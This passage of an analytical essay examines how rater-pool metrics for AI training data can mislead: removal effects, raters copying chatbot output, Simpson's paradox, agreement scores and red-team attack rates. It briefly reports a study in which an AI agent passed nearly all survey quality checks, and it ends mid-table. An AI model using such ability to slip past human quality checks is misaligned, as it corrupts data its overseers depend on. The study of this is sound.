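Hata and colleagues had used the same 95% requirement. It no longer helps, possibly because nearly everyone meets it, as an earlier study cited by Shimoni and Axelrod found. So a developer that keeps the same entry rule for years can't assume it is still recruiting raters of the same quality.

The work recorded under one account may not all come from one person. Hata and colleagues identified workers by their MTurk account numbers, and the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell such numbers. In a developer's records, an account's new owner would look like an existing rater whose quality had suddenly changed.

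### Removing raters on a noisy score

Firing the lowest scorers usually raises the pool average, but by less than their scores suggest. In the earlier pool, true accuracy averages 80% and each rater answers 100 gold items a quarter. The bottom fifth score 71%, but their true accuracy averages 74.5%, because their low scores are partly due to bad luck (regression to the mean).

If the developer removes them, the remaining raters average 82.2% for that quarter, and the developer may expect the same next quarter. They then average 81.4%. The removal has raised the pool's average by 1.4 points, rather than the 2.2 points the developer may have expected, and no individual rater has improved.

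Comparing the people who left with their replacements exaggerates the benefit much more. If the new hires average 80%, scores in the refilled positions rise by 9 points, of which only 5.5 reflect a difference in skill. Even if all raters were equally skilled, the bottom fifth would score about 74.4% through bad luck and their replacements would average 80%. The developer would see a gain of 5.6 points in those positions, but the pool average would stay at 80%.

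After a removal, the whole pool's average can also rise for unrelated reasons. Developers are most likely to fire raters after a bad month, and the average often recovers from a bad month on its own. Suppose the average falls from 80% to 77% because of a difficult batch of tasks. The developer fires the worst 2% of raters, and the average returns to 80%. Even if those raters had scored only 60%, removing them would have raised the average by just 0.3 points, and the rest of the recovery came from easier tasks.

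Some workers in the threshold experiment also rose from below 70% to above 96% without any removal. Some of them may have made a mistake early on. If the rating counted only the checks answered so far, one error in the first three would have put a new worker at 67%. If the researchers had fired these workers and hired others, the replacements would have seemed much better.

To measure what a removal achieves, the developer can keep a random sample of the raters it plans to remove working for another month. If it is worried about quality, it can leave their answers out of the training data. If their scores rise to match the replacements' scores, the removal has achieved nothing.

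### Raters who use AI

The evidence that individual workers are stable dates from before ChatGPT. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of MTurk workers used a language model to summarise research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated about a third for the same kind of task on the research platform Prolific. Both estimates are old and apply to a task that language models do well, so they are weak evidence of how many raters use AI now.

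More recent evidence is disputed. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a later study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but 16% of the 400 from MTurk. Prolific paid for that study and has not let outsiders test its detector.

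In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that AI agents' ability to pass a test doesn't show that they have entered real survey panels. They also distinguish such agents from people who use a chatbot for help. For a developer with contracted raters, raters who use chatbots are probably the more immediate problem.

A rater who starts copying a model's answers could go from 80% to 92% on gold items overnight, which would look like rapid learning on a chart of individual scores. The scores of everyone who copies that model could then rise again on the day its maker releases a better version. Stable scores before 2023 are therefore weak evidence that scores are stable now.

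### The dismissals of September 2026

AI companies have dismissed people for using AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation published in September, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

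Another contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. This is too vague to calculate how much the dismissals changed any pool average, and Cox did not report the quality scores of the people who left.

Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. One document bans them from using AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Speed alone is a risky clue because the checkers on MTurk also became 25% faster through honest practice. Reviewers who relied on it too heavily would remove some of the most experienced raters.

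Asking people whether they used AI isn't reliable. In the Prolific experiments, simple signs such as text pasted from ChatGPT's website identified 31 workers, and only 11 of them admitted using it. Raters who only choose between two answers may leave no text to examine. For such cases, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that measures how well workers' answers predict each other after accounting for a language model's answers. If two workers merely copy the model, their answers should have no remaining correlation.

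### Better data with a lower score

Removing raters who rely on AI can lower a pool's measured accuracy. Suppose 70 raters judge answers themselves and score 80% on gold items, while 30 copy a model's judgments and score 92%. The pool averages 83.6%. If the developer dismisses all 30, the average falls to 80%, even though the remaining raters are working as before.

This difference in scores is plausible. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with them less often. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries probably written with AI kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, while the other summaries kept 31.2%. Among the summaries that seemed to be human, those from workers directly asked not to use AI kept fewer keywords.

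The data could still be better without the AI users, because people who copy the same model also copy its mistakes. Suppose the developer collects five judgments on each item and takes the majority answer. If all five raters copy a model that is right 92% of the time, the majority answer will also be right 92% of the time. With five raters who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, it will be right 94.2% of the time. Human raters also share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

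Copied answers are also less varied. On Veselovsky and colleagues' similarity measure, the AI summaries scored 45.6% and the human ones 27.1%. Developers who collect preference data pay to learn what people think, and they could get a model's opinion more cheaply by asking the model. A rater's copied answers may be correct on gold items, but the copied answers on ordinary tasks still aren't human preferences.

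AI help may improve the data for some work. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use of language models as cheating. If the developer wants accurate medical facts and doesn't need independent human judgments, dismissing raters who check their answers with a good model could worsen both the score and the data.

Other dismissals can push the average in the opposite direction. A contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices should score about 50% on gold items with two options, so removing such a person raises both measured accuracy and data quality.

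In a large project, the two kinds of removal could almost cancel out. Suppose 60 raters work honestly and score 80%, 30 copy a model and score 92%, and 10 choose at random and score 50%. The pool averages 80.6%. If the developer dismisses the last two groups, the average falls only to 80%, even though 40 of the original 100 raters had not been judging the answers.

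## Simpson's paradox when tasks and cohorts shift

A rater pool's average quality can fall even as its raters get better at every kind of task, if harder tasks make up a growing share of the work. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, named after Edward Simpson, who discussed such reversals in 1951. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) traces similar observations back to 1899.

### What makes a reversal possible

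Divide the work into groups, such as easy and hard items, or raters who joined in different years. If $q_{kt}$ is group $k$'s average in period $t$ and $Q_t$ is the pool average, the full form of the paradox is

$$q_{k2} > q_{k1} \ \text{ for every group } k, \quad \text{but} \quad Q_2 < Q_1$$

or the same with both signs reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) also includes cases where the groups stay flat and only the combined figure moves. The pool of 80 raters whose average rose by 6 points as weaker raters quit is one of these, because neither the strong nor the weak group changed.

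Simpson's paradox is the extreme case of a composition effect, in which a change in the mix of raters or tasks outweighs a real change that all the groups share. The Will Rogers effect comes instead from people moving between groups. The two effects can occur together, as in the invented xAI team, where both tier averages fell while the team average rose.

Suppose raters score 90% on easy items and 60% on hard ones. They then improve by 3 points on both, while easy items fall from 80% of the work to half:

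| | Easy items | Hard items | Easy share of work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 90% | 60% | 80% | 84% |
| Quarter 2 | 93% | 63% | 50% | 78% |

If both groups gain the same amount $g$, the change in the average is

$$\Delta Q = g + \Delta s \,(q_{\text{easy}} - q_{\text{hard}})$$

where $s$ is the share of easy items. Here that is 3 − 0.3 × 30 = −6 points. The average would have stayed at 84% if the easy share had fallen by only 10 percentage points, so any larger fall hides the improvement.

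In the formula, a reversal requires both a change in the groups' shares and a difference between their scores. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, prove this for trends in general. A developer that doesn't know the shares can still rule out a reversal if the lowest new score is higher than the highest old score. If the groups' scores had risen from 70% and 66% to 76% and 72%, no change in the mix could have lowered the average. In the example above, the new score on hard items (63%) is below the old score on easy ones (90%), so a reversal is possible.

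The paradox is rare in randomly generated data, with a probability of no more than about 3% in simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the task mix in a rating project doesn't change at random, and there are good reasons to expect the tasks to get harder.

### Why rating work gets harder

As a model improves, both answers in a comparison are more likely to be good. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of near-ties rose sharply over successive batches as the model improved. Its raters also agreed with each other less on similar pairs than on distinct ones, so overall agreement could have fallen without any rater becoming less careful.

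In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They chose the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If slight preferences had made up 80% of the comparisons instead of 39%, the same people would have repeated their choice about 62% of the time. With so few comparisons, the gap between clear and slight preferences could be due to chance, but it fits what Meta found.

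The researchers then tested their models only on the clear preferences, which is a reasonable way to get a cleaner test. But if a developer began dropping close calls from its quality reports, its raters' reported consistency would rise from 68.0% to 73.9% even though the raters had not changed.

Developers can also make the task mix harder on purpose to save money. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair of answers and trained a reward model on those labels. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model supported the label, then sent human raters pairs from the range where its support was weak or negative. On two preference datasets, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work.

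If the raters in the example switched to a system like this and saw only hard items, their average would drop from 84% to 63%, despite the 3-point improvement. The real drop might be smaller, because a pair that confuses a language model may be easy for a person. The developer would also lose most of its evidence about easy items. Xu and colleagues ask people to check some easy pairs, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. In a project with 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 items, and chance would typically move a score of 93% on 100 items by 2 or 3 points.

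The tasks can change in ways other than difficulty. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of chat models in production, reports that reward models correctly predicted only about 50–60% of the preferences in later batches they hadn't trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. The batches evidently differed a good deal, though a change of raters could partly explain why.

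### Cohorts on Reddit

The groups can also be cohorts, meaning people who joined at about the same time. *Averaging Gone Wrong* gives a large-scale example based on 1.17 billion Reddit comments. The following figures show average comment length, presumably in characters, for three of its cohorts and for all users:

| Year | Joined 2008 | Joined 2010 | Joined 2012 | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
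| 2008 | 198 | – | – | 204 |
| 2010 | 204 | 184 | – | 193 |
| 2012 | 221 | 197 | 167 | 178 |
| 2014 | 229 | 204 | 172 | 176 |

Between 2010 and 2014, average comment length rose by 20 to 28 characters in every cohort that was already on the site, but the average for all users fell by 17. Later cohorts wrote shorter comments and were much larger, so they pulled the overall average down. An analyst who saw only the overall average might have looked for ways to make users put in more effort, even though existing users were already writing more per comment.

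The overall yearly average rose by 4 characters in 2009 and by 2 in 2014, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it fell over any fixed period is slightly too strong. Within cohorts, comments usually got shorter just after people joined and then lengthened, so the cohorts' growth wasn't perfectly steady either.

Users quitting doesn't explain why comments grew longer within cohorts. Those who left early wrote longer comments, so their departure should have lowered their cohort's average. When the researchers divided each cohort by how long people stayed, comments still grew longer in every group.

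The number of posts per user also rose within cohorts, but this was because the less active users left first. Those who stayed posted at a steady or slightly falling rate. Splitting users by joining year therefore gave the right answer for comment length but wrongly suggested that people posted more as they gained experience. A developer that sees the scores of its 2025 recruits rise still has to check whether the weaker ones have left.

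Later cohorts may write shorter comments partly because comments were already shorter when they joined. In their first month, new users wrote comments about as long as the site's average for the previous month. New raters who learn from existing raters' answers could pick up bad habits in the same way, so a weak cohort doesn't necessarily mean recruiting was poor.

### Raters recruited later

Cohorts can differ even when they join only days apart. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) recruited annotators on Prolific to decide whether news interviewers were paraphrasing their guests. Candidates first took a training session, planned to last 15 minutes, with two comprehension checks and two attention checks. Of the 347 people who started, 95 gave up and 126 failed at least one check.

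For the first set of 100 interview excerpts, the researchers trained people on six different days in June 2023. Those trained later passed fewer checks and took longer. The researchers write that the reason is "not quite clear" to them, and they recruited everyone at once for later rounds.

This is better evidence of a difference between recruits than the monthly COVID-19 study on MTurk, where the statements may have become harder to judge. Here the later recruits did the same kind of training within the same month. They were also slower, so they probably weren't just rushing. The keenest and most experienced Prolific users may take new studies first, which could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't test this.

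Wegmann and colleagues expect little effect on their published data because they excluded everyone who failed the four checks. Still, some weak candidates will pass by luck, and a weaker cohort will include more of them.

A difference in quality between early and late recruits can reverse a trend even after recruiting has stopped. Suppose early recruits improve from 88% to 90% over a month and late recruits improve from 78% to 80%. If the late recruits' share of the work grows from 20% to 60%, perhaps because the early recruits are losing interest, the average per task falls from 86% to 84%. The developer could easily blame the tasks or the guidelines for the decline, even though every rater may have improved.

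### Searching for reversals automatically

A developer can group its records by language, vendor, shift, task type and so on, and may not know in advance which grouping matters. Alipourfard and colleagues wrote a program to search for reversals. For each pair of variables, it fits a trend line between the first variable and the outcome using all the data. Then it divides the data into bins by the second variable and fits a separate line in each bin. It classifies each line as rising, falling or flat, and treats any trend that isn't statistically significant as flat. The program reports the pair if the overall direction differs from the average direction across the bins.

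They tested the program on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where the person asking can accept one answer as the best. The data covered 9.6 million questions from 2008 to 2014. The program checked all 110 ordered pairs of the 11 variables and found seven reversals.

One of these involved sessions, which the researchers defined as runs of answers without a break of more than 100 minutes. Overall, answers written later in a session were more likely to be accepted. But in sessions of any given length, each answer was less likely to be accepted than the one before. People who wrote only one answer had the lowest acceptance rate, and they lowered the average for first answers but not for later ones.

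The same could happen in a rating shift. Suppose half the raters do one block of tasks a day and score 70%, while the other half do two blocks and score 90% and then 86%. The average rises from 80% in the first block to 86% in the second, although everyone who did both blocks got worse. A developer that relied on the average might lengthen its shifts.

This kind of search needs a lot of data. In a small rater pool, few bins would contain enough records to show a significant trend. If none did, the program would treat every bin as flat and report that a significant overall trend had disappeared. The program also weights all bins equally, regardless of how many records they contain. A reported pair is therefore a reason to look more closely at the numbers.

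Later work has refined the search. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) aims to avoid reporting the same reversal several times. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) separates reversals caused by an uneven mix of subgroups from those in which the subgroups respond differently. A developer cannot use the original program or a longer list of reversals to determine which of the two conflicting trends to act on.

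### Which figure to believe

It's tempting to assume that the more detailed figures are always right. Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, argues that the choice depends on what caused what, and that the data alone can't settle it. He uses an invented drug trial in which patients chose whether to take the drug:

| | Recovered with drug | Recovered without drug |
|---|---|---|
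| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug looks helpful in the combined figures but harmful to both men and women in the separate ones. The separate figures are correct in this case, because men recover more often than women with or without the drug and were also more likely to take it, which makes the drug look better than it is when the sexes are combined.

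The same numbers could instead describe patients grouped by their blood pressure after treatment, with normal pressure in the first row and high pressure in the second. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, the combined figures are right, because comparing only patients with equal blood pressure leaves out much of the drug's benefit.

Pearl's back-door criterion is a general rule for choosing a grouping when estimating how one thing affects another. The cause must not affect which group a case ends up in, and the grouping must block every "back-door" path, meaning every connection between cause and outcome that starts with something influencing the cause. Sex meets the criterion in the first version of the example, but blood pressure fails in the second because the drug changes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still debate whether Pearl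 has correctly explained the paradox, but the value of such methods for separating causes from mere associations is uncontroversial.

In the example where the average fell from 84% to 78%, a manager may want to know whether another quarter's experience made raters better. The items got harder because of the newer model, not because of the raters' experience, so the manager should compare results within each group of items and conclude that raters improved by 3 points. This assumes that the items within each group stayed equally difficult, which the developer would have to check separately.

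A buyer judging the latest labels should still use the combined figure, because the new data really is only 78% accurate.

### When splitting misleads

Splitting gives the wrong answer when the groups are themselves a result of quality. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 100 of its 200 raters to a training course, which improves everyone who takes it by exactly 5 points. Afterwards, anyone who scores at least 80% gets "trusted" status:

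| | Without course | With course |
|---|---|---|
| 40 strong raters | 92% | 97% |
| 30 middling raters | 77% | 82% |
| 30 weak raters | 65% | 70% |
| Average of trusted raters | 92% | 90.6% |
| Average of other raters | 71% | 70% |
| Average of all 100 | 79.4% | 84.4% |

Raters who took the course score lower than those who didn't, in both the trusted group and the other group. This is because the course lifted the 30 middling raters into the trusted group, which lowered both groups' averages (the Will Rogers effect). A manager who always preferred the separate figures for each group would cancel a course that worked for everyone. Because the developer assigned raters at random, the combined figures give the correct gain of 5 points.

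Pearl proves that if an action raises the chance of success in every group and doesn't change the groups' relative sizes, it must also raise the overall chance. Here the course increased the trusted group from 40 raters to 70, so this result doesn't apply.

One of the Stack Exchange reversals has the same problem. Users who had written more answers were more likely to have their next one accepted, but among users with the same reputation score, they were less likely. People earn reputation partly by having answers accepted, so if two users have the same reputation and one needed ten times as many answers to earn it, that user was probably worse at answering all along. Splitting users by reputation therefore doesn't show that practice makes people worse. Alipourfard and colleagues similarly conclude that those who reach a given reputation with fewer answers are "simply better at answering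 questions".

Difficulty labels can also cause Simpson's paradox. If a developer labels an item hard whenever raters disagree about it, some items will move from hard to easy as raters improve. These items may be easier than the remaining hard items but harder than the other easy ones, so accuracy could fall in both groups even while raters improve. Grouping comparisons by whether the rater called one answer "much better" or "slightly better" carries a similar risk, because raters may become more confident with practice. The developer should assign the labels before raters see the items and use the same rule in every period.

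Comparing raters within groups that existed before the course can still mislead. Suppose raters volunteer for a course because they are ambitious, and ambition is unrelated to accuracy. Suppose also that the developer had already given badges to raters who were either ambitious or very accurate. Badge holders who skip the course are mostly unambitious, so they must have earned their badges through accuracy. Among badge holders, raters who take the course will therefore look less accurate than those who skip it, even if the course has no effect. Comparing all volunteers with all non-volunteers would avoid this error.

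A developer also cannot solve the problem by splitting the data further. Pearl shows that each added factor can reverse the result, and that the correct answer can alternate between the split and combined figures. A team with records of language, vendor, shift and task type could probably find some grouping in which its raters improved. It should choose the grouping before looking at the scores, and write down why it believes the groups affect quality and not the other way round.

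## Agreement scores that depend on who is in the pool

A rater's score on gold items depends on that rater's answers and the answer key. A rater's agreement rate depends on their own answers and everyone else's, so it can change even if they work exactly as before. If raters with unusual views leave the pool, the agreement rate rises, even on questions with no correct answer.

### How removing dissenters raises agreement

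Suppose a developer asks 100 raters whether a chatbot should tell jokes about religion, and 70 say yes while 30 say no. If a share $p$ of the pool gives one of the two answers, the chance that two randomly drawn raters agree is

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If 70 of 100 raters say yes and 30 say no, two raters drawn at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. (This formula allows for drawing the same person twice; two different people would agree 57.6% of the time.) The developer then removes 15 of the 30 who said no, perhaps because their agreement scores were low. The remaining pool is 82% yes, and the agreement rate rises to 71%, even though nobody has changed an opinion or corrected an error.

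| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who say yes | 70 | 70 |
| Raters who say no | 30 | 15 |
| How often a "yes" rater agrees with a random rater | 70% | 82% |
| How often a "no" rater agrees with a random rater | 30% | 18% |
| Average agreement | 58% | 71% |

Comparing the same people before and after doesn't remove this effect, because their individual scores change too. The 85 stayers averaged 62.9% before the removal and 70.9% after it, so splitting the 12.9-point rise between stayers and leavers would attribute 8 points to improvement by the stayers. The developer can avoid this by measuring only how often the 85 agree with one another in both periods, which gives 70.9% each time.

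Correcting for chance doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose the developer asks many questions that split the pool this way, with the same 30 people dissenting each time and the majority answering yes to half the questions and no to the other half. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so Cohen's kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.42 when the pool changes.

Agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the question is factual and only the 30 dissenters know the answer. Removing half of them lowers the pool's accuracy from 30% to 18% but raises agreement to 71%. Conversely, hiring another 40 people who say no would split the original pool evenly and lower agreement to 50%. A developer that broadens its pool to include more points of view should expect its agreement rate to fall.

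Agreement can also stay almost the same when all the raters change. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) repeated a well-known exercise in which people score how similar two words are in meaning. In the original, single ratings had a reliability (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.6. Nearly twenty years later, single ratings from new raters on MTurk had a reliability of 0.574.

The score also depends on whether the developer compares individual ratings or averages. In the same experiment, averages of 13 ratings had a reliability of 0.940, because averaging largely cancels out individual differences. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of individual ratings, which describes the rating process, alongside the reliability of averages, which describes the data that people use. Averages can be reliable even when raters disagree. On the question about jokes, two panels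 of 13 raters from the original pool would reach the same majority verdict 88% of the time, although 30% of the pool disagrees with it.

### Reward-model accuracy can rise too

Developers often test a reward model on held-out labels, which are comparisons they kept out of its training data. If the model has no information about who supplied each label, it does best by always predicting the majority's answer. On the question about jokes, such a model would be right 70% of the time with labels from the original pool and 82% of the time with labels from the smaller one, so the developer would see a gain of 12 percentage points even though the model hadn't changed.

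It can check for this by keeping the old held-out labels and testing every new reward model on them as well. The model in the example would still score 70%.

*Llama 2* reports that Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch of preference labels for testing, so the test labels changed as the project went on. The final helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices that raters had called "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those they had called negligibly better or were unsure about. Removing raters who dissent on close calls could therefore make a reward model look more accurate. *Llama 2* argues that, all else being equal, a more accurate reward model directly improves the chatbot. That holds only if the people supplying the test labels also stay the same.

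### How OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and OpenAI compared both sets of judgments with its own. Candidates also wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts, and researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but these were soft cut-offs, and the final choice was subjective.

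That is a demanding standard, because OpenAI's own researchers had matched each other only 73% of the time in the earlier summarization project.

OpenAI then checked whether its results held for other raters. It divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. The small gap suggests that the selected raters had fairly similar preferences. But all five groups had passed the same screening, so the test can't show how well the models would predict the choices of people who failed the screening.

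The separate group of raters hired without the screening test also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3. This is good evidence that the improvement was real, but people with quite different values could still agree that one model is much better than another. Their differences would matter more in close comparisons.

### Llama 2's reliability scores

Agreement also depends on the model that raters are judging. To test the safety of its Llama 2 chat models and several competitors, Meta had three raters score each response on a five-point scale, where the lowest two scores meant a safety violation. It measured agreement with Gwet's AC, another statistic that corrects for chance. *Llama 2* reports that agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the batch. It was lower for batches with many violations, such as Vicuna's, and higher for batches with few. Agreement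 on Meta's own chat models averaged 0.92.

For a simple choice between "safe" and "violation", the statistic is

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $\pi$ is the share of ratings that report a violation. Suppose raters correctly recognise 95% of safe responses and 80% of violations, and make their mistakes independently. The same raters judge two models:

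| | Model with 5% violations | Model with 40% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 89.4% | 81.5% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.59 |

Gwet's statistic is much lower for the less safe model, as in Meta's results, although the raters are equally good in both columns. Kappa is higher for that model because it estimates chance agreement differently. A developer whose model became safer over a year could therefore report that its raters had improved or got worse, depending on which statistic it chose.

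The range from 0.70 to 0.95 is therefore weak evidence about differences between Meta's raters, though changes in who worked on each batch may have contributed to it. In another part of the project, where people wrote example answers for training, Meta did find that data from different vendors and platforms led to markedly different model performance.

### What newer pipelines disclose

Outsiders know less about how companies now select raters. Coyne's survey appeared in 2026, but most of the company pipelines it examines date from 2019 to 2022. Unless a company describes how it selects raters, a reader can't tell whether a higher agreement rate came from better judgment or from a narrower pool. The company could settle this by publishing how many raters it removed for disagreeing and the agreement rate with and without them.

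Adding AI raters can also change agreement scores. Coyne describes training on rankings produced by a language model as a major new trend. Suppose a developer replaces half of the original 100 raters, chosen at random, with copies of a model that always outputs yes. Now 85% of the ratings are yes, and agreement rises from 58% to 74.5%. Anyone comparing this figure with an older one would need to know how many raters were human.

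### Is dissent an error?

Whether the rise from 58% to 71% is an improvement depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the second, raters provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, raters have authority: they represent the public and have some right to decide how the model should behave.

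Under extension, a rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule the rater. Disagreement about a fact also suggests that someone is wrong. Coyne therefore considers agreement between raters a suitable check for extension and for factual evidence, but not when raters show what the public thinks or decide on its behalf.

Applied to the pool of 100, the roles lead to different verdicts on the same removal:

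| Role of the raters | Effect of removing 15 dissenters |
|---|---|
| Extending the judgment of designers who would say yes | Better: matching labels rise from 70% to 82% |
| Extending the judgment of designers who would say no | Worse: matching labels fall from 30% to 18% |
| Showing the opinion of a public that is 70% yes | Worse: the pool now overstates support by 12 points |
| Deciding on the public's behalf | Worse: half of the opposing votes are gone |

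The third verdict would change if 82% of the public would actually say yes, because the original pool would then have included too many dissenters. The developer could learn this by surveying the public, but not from the agreement rate.

Dissent can be valuable on factual questions too. Coyne cites the argument that only people in certain situations can anticipate how a decision will harm them. The only rater to flag a comment as a slur against their own group may be right, but a filter based on agreement would count the flag against them.

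A pipeline may mix these roles. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. But OpenAI asked candidate raters which groups' sensitivities they could judge, which suggests it also wanted evidence its researchers lacked. Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence. It let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. The 63% agreement between those raters and Anthropic's researchers is hard to interpret, because it is a poor result if the researchers were better judges but may be harmless if the raters knew things the researchers didn't.

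Vague instructions make agreement depend more on who is in the pool. A rater told only to check that an answer is harmless may apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain the low agreement rates in published work. If so, a developer could raise agreement by telling raters which standard to apply, without replacing them or making them more careful.

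Coyne recommends treating different kinds of question separately. Designers could decide the chatbot's tone, knowledgeable raters could check medication doses, and representative groups could judge what is offensive or how to handle political controversies. Separate groups would be more expensive, but a developer with a single pool can still report agreement separately for each kind of question. A rise in agreement on medication doses would usually be good news, but if agreement rose on political questions, the developer would have reason to check who had left the pool.

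The developer still needs to find careless raters, who also disagree with others more than usual. Asking some questions twice can help, because a rater who chooses at random will repeat a yes-or-no answer only about half the time, while one with a firm minority view will usually repeat it. A dissenter who also does well on gold items is probably not careless.

### When standards change instead

An average score can also rise because raters become more generous. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large online labour market where employers can rate remote workers from one to five stars after each contract. The average rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

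Better workers joining or weaker ones leaving could have caused this increase. Filippas and colleagues first checked separate groups of contracts and found a similar rise among first-time and experienced users, first and repeat contracts between the same two people, cheap and expensive jobs, and the two most common types of task. A shift in the mix of these groups therefore can't explain most of the increase. But the newcomers of 2015 might still have been better workers than the newcomers of 2007.

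To allow for this, they compared the stars with the written reviews. They trained a model to predict stars from the text of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. If the workers had improved, the reviews should have become warmer along with the scores. The predicted average rose from 3.96 to 4.25 stars, while the actual average rose to 4.86, so about 68% of the increase came from lower standards:

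$$\frac{4.86 - 4.25}{4.86 - 3.96} \approx 0.68$$

Training the model on a larger set of later reviews gave 57%. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, put the share at "at least 35-45%". The exact figure is uncertain, but all three estimates are substantial. Over time, the same words came with higher scores. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

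Filippas and colleagues tested whether strict employers had left while generous ones stayed. They took the employers active in early 2009 and measured how generous their stars were compared with their written reviews. The generous employers were no more likely than the strict ones to be active in later years. This test doesn't cover employers who joined after 2009, who may have been more generous from the start.

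The best evidence that individual employers changed their standards comes from private feedback. For several months starting in June 2014, the platform asked employers for a second score that workers and other employers would not see. The private scores fell while the public ones rose slightly. The same employers gave both scores for the same contracts, so a change in membership can't explain the divergence.

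In March 2015, the platform announced that it would publish averages of the private scores, in batches large enough to hide who had given which score. The scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. The gap between scores and tone widened almost as much within individual employers as it did overall.

Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers were reluctant to harm workers' prospects. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% still gave four or more stars in public. Reviewers who score raters' work may feel the same reluctance if they know that a low score can lead to dismissal.

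A developer can test whether its reviewers have become more generous by giving them a mixture of old and new work without the dates or original scores. If the old work scores higher than it did the first time, they probably have. The rate at which reviewers agree could give the opposite impression, that the feedback has improved. In the labour market, two ratings drawn at random would both have been five stars about 11% of the time at the start and 72% at the end, because by then almost everyone was getting five stars.

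## Red-team success rates and who is attacking

A red team's success rate depends on the attackers and the judges as well as the model. If successes per hour fall by half, the model may be safer, but the best attackers may also have left, the others may be tired, or the judges may have become stricter. To tell whether its model is safer, a developer has to hold the attackers and the judging constant. It has to hold the model constant to tell whether its red team is improving, which is awkward because the purpose of red-teaming is to change the model.

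### Meta's falling attack rate

In 2023, Meta tracked the safety of its Llama 2 chat models by counting how many prompts per person per hour drew a response that broke its rules. For the smallest model, 7B, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of red teaming and retraining. More than 350 people took part in the whole project, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors, and some were experts in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud. Meta ran the rounds over several months with various groups, but published only overall rates.

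Suppose skilled attackers find 3.3 such prompts an hour and everyone else finds 0.3. If a share $s$ of the team is skilled, the team's average is

$$3.3s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 3s$$

This gives 1.8 when half the team is skilled and 0.45 when only 5% is. The whole fall could therefore come from a change in the team, a change in the model, or some of each:

| | Skilled share | Rate of skilled attackers | Rate of others | Team average |
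|---|---|---|---|---|
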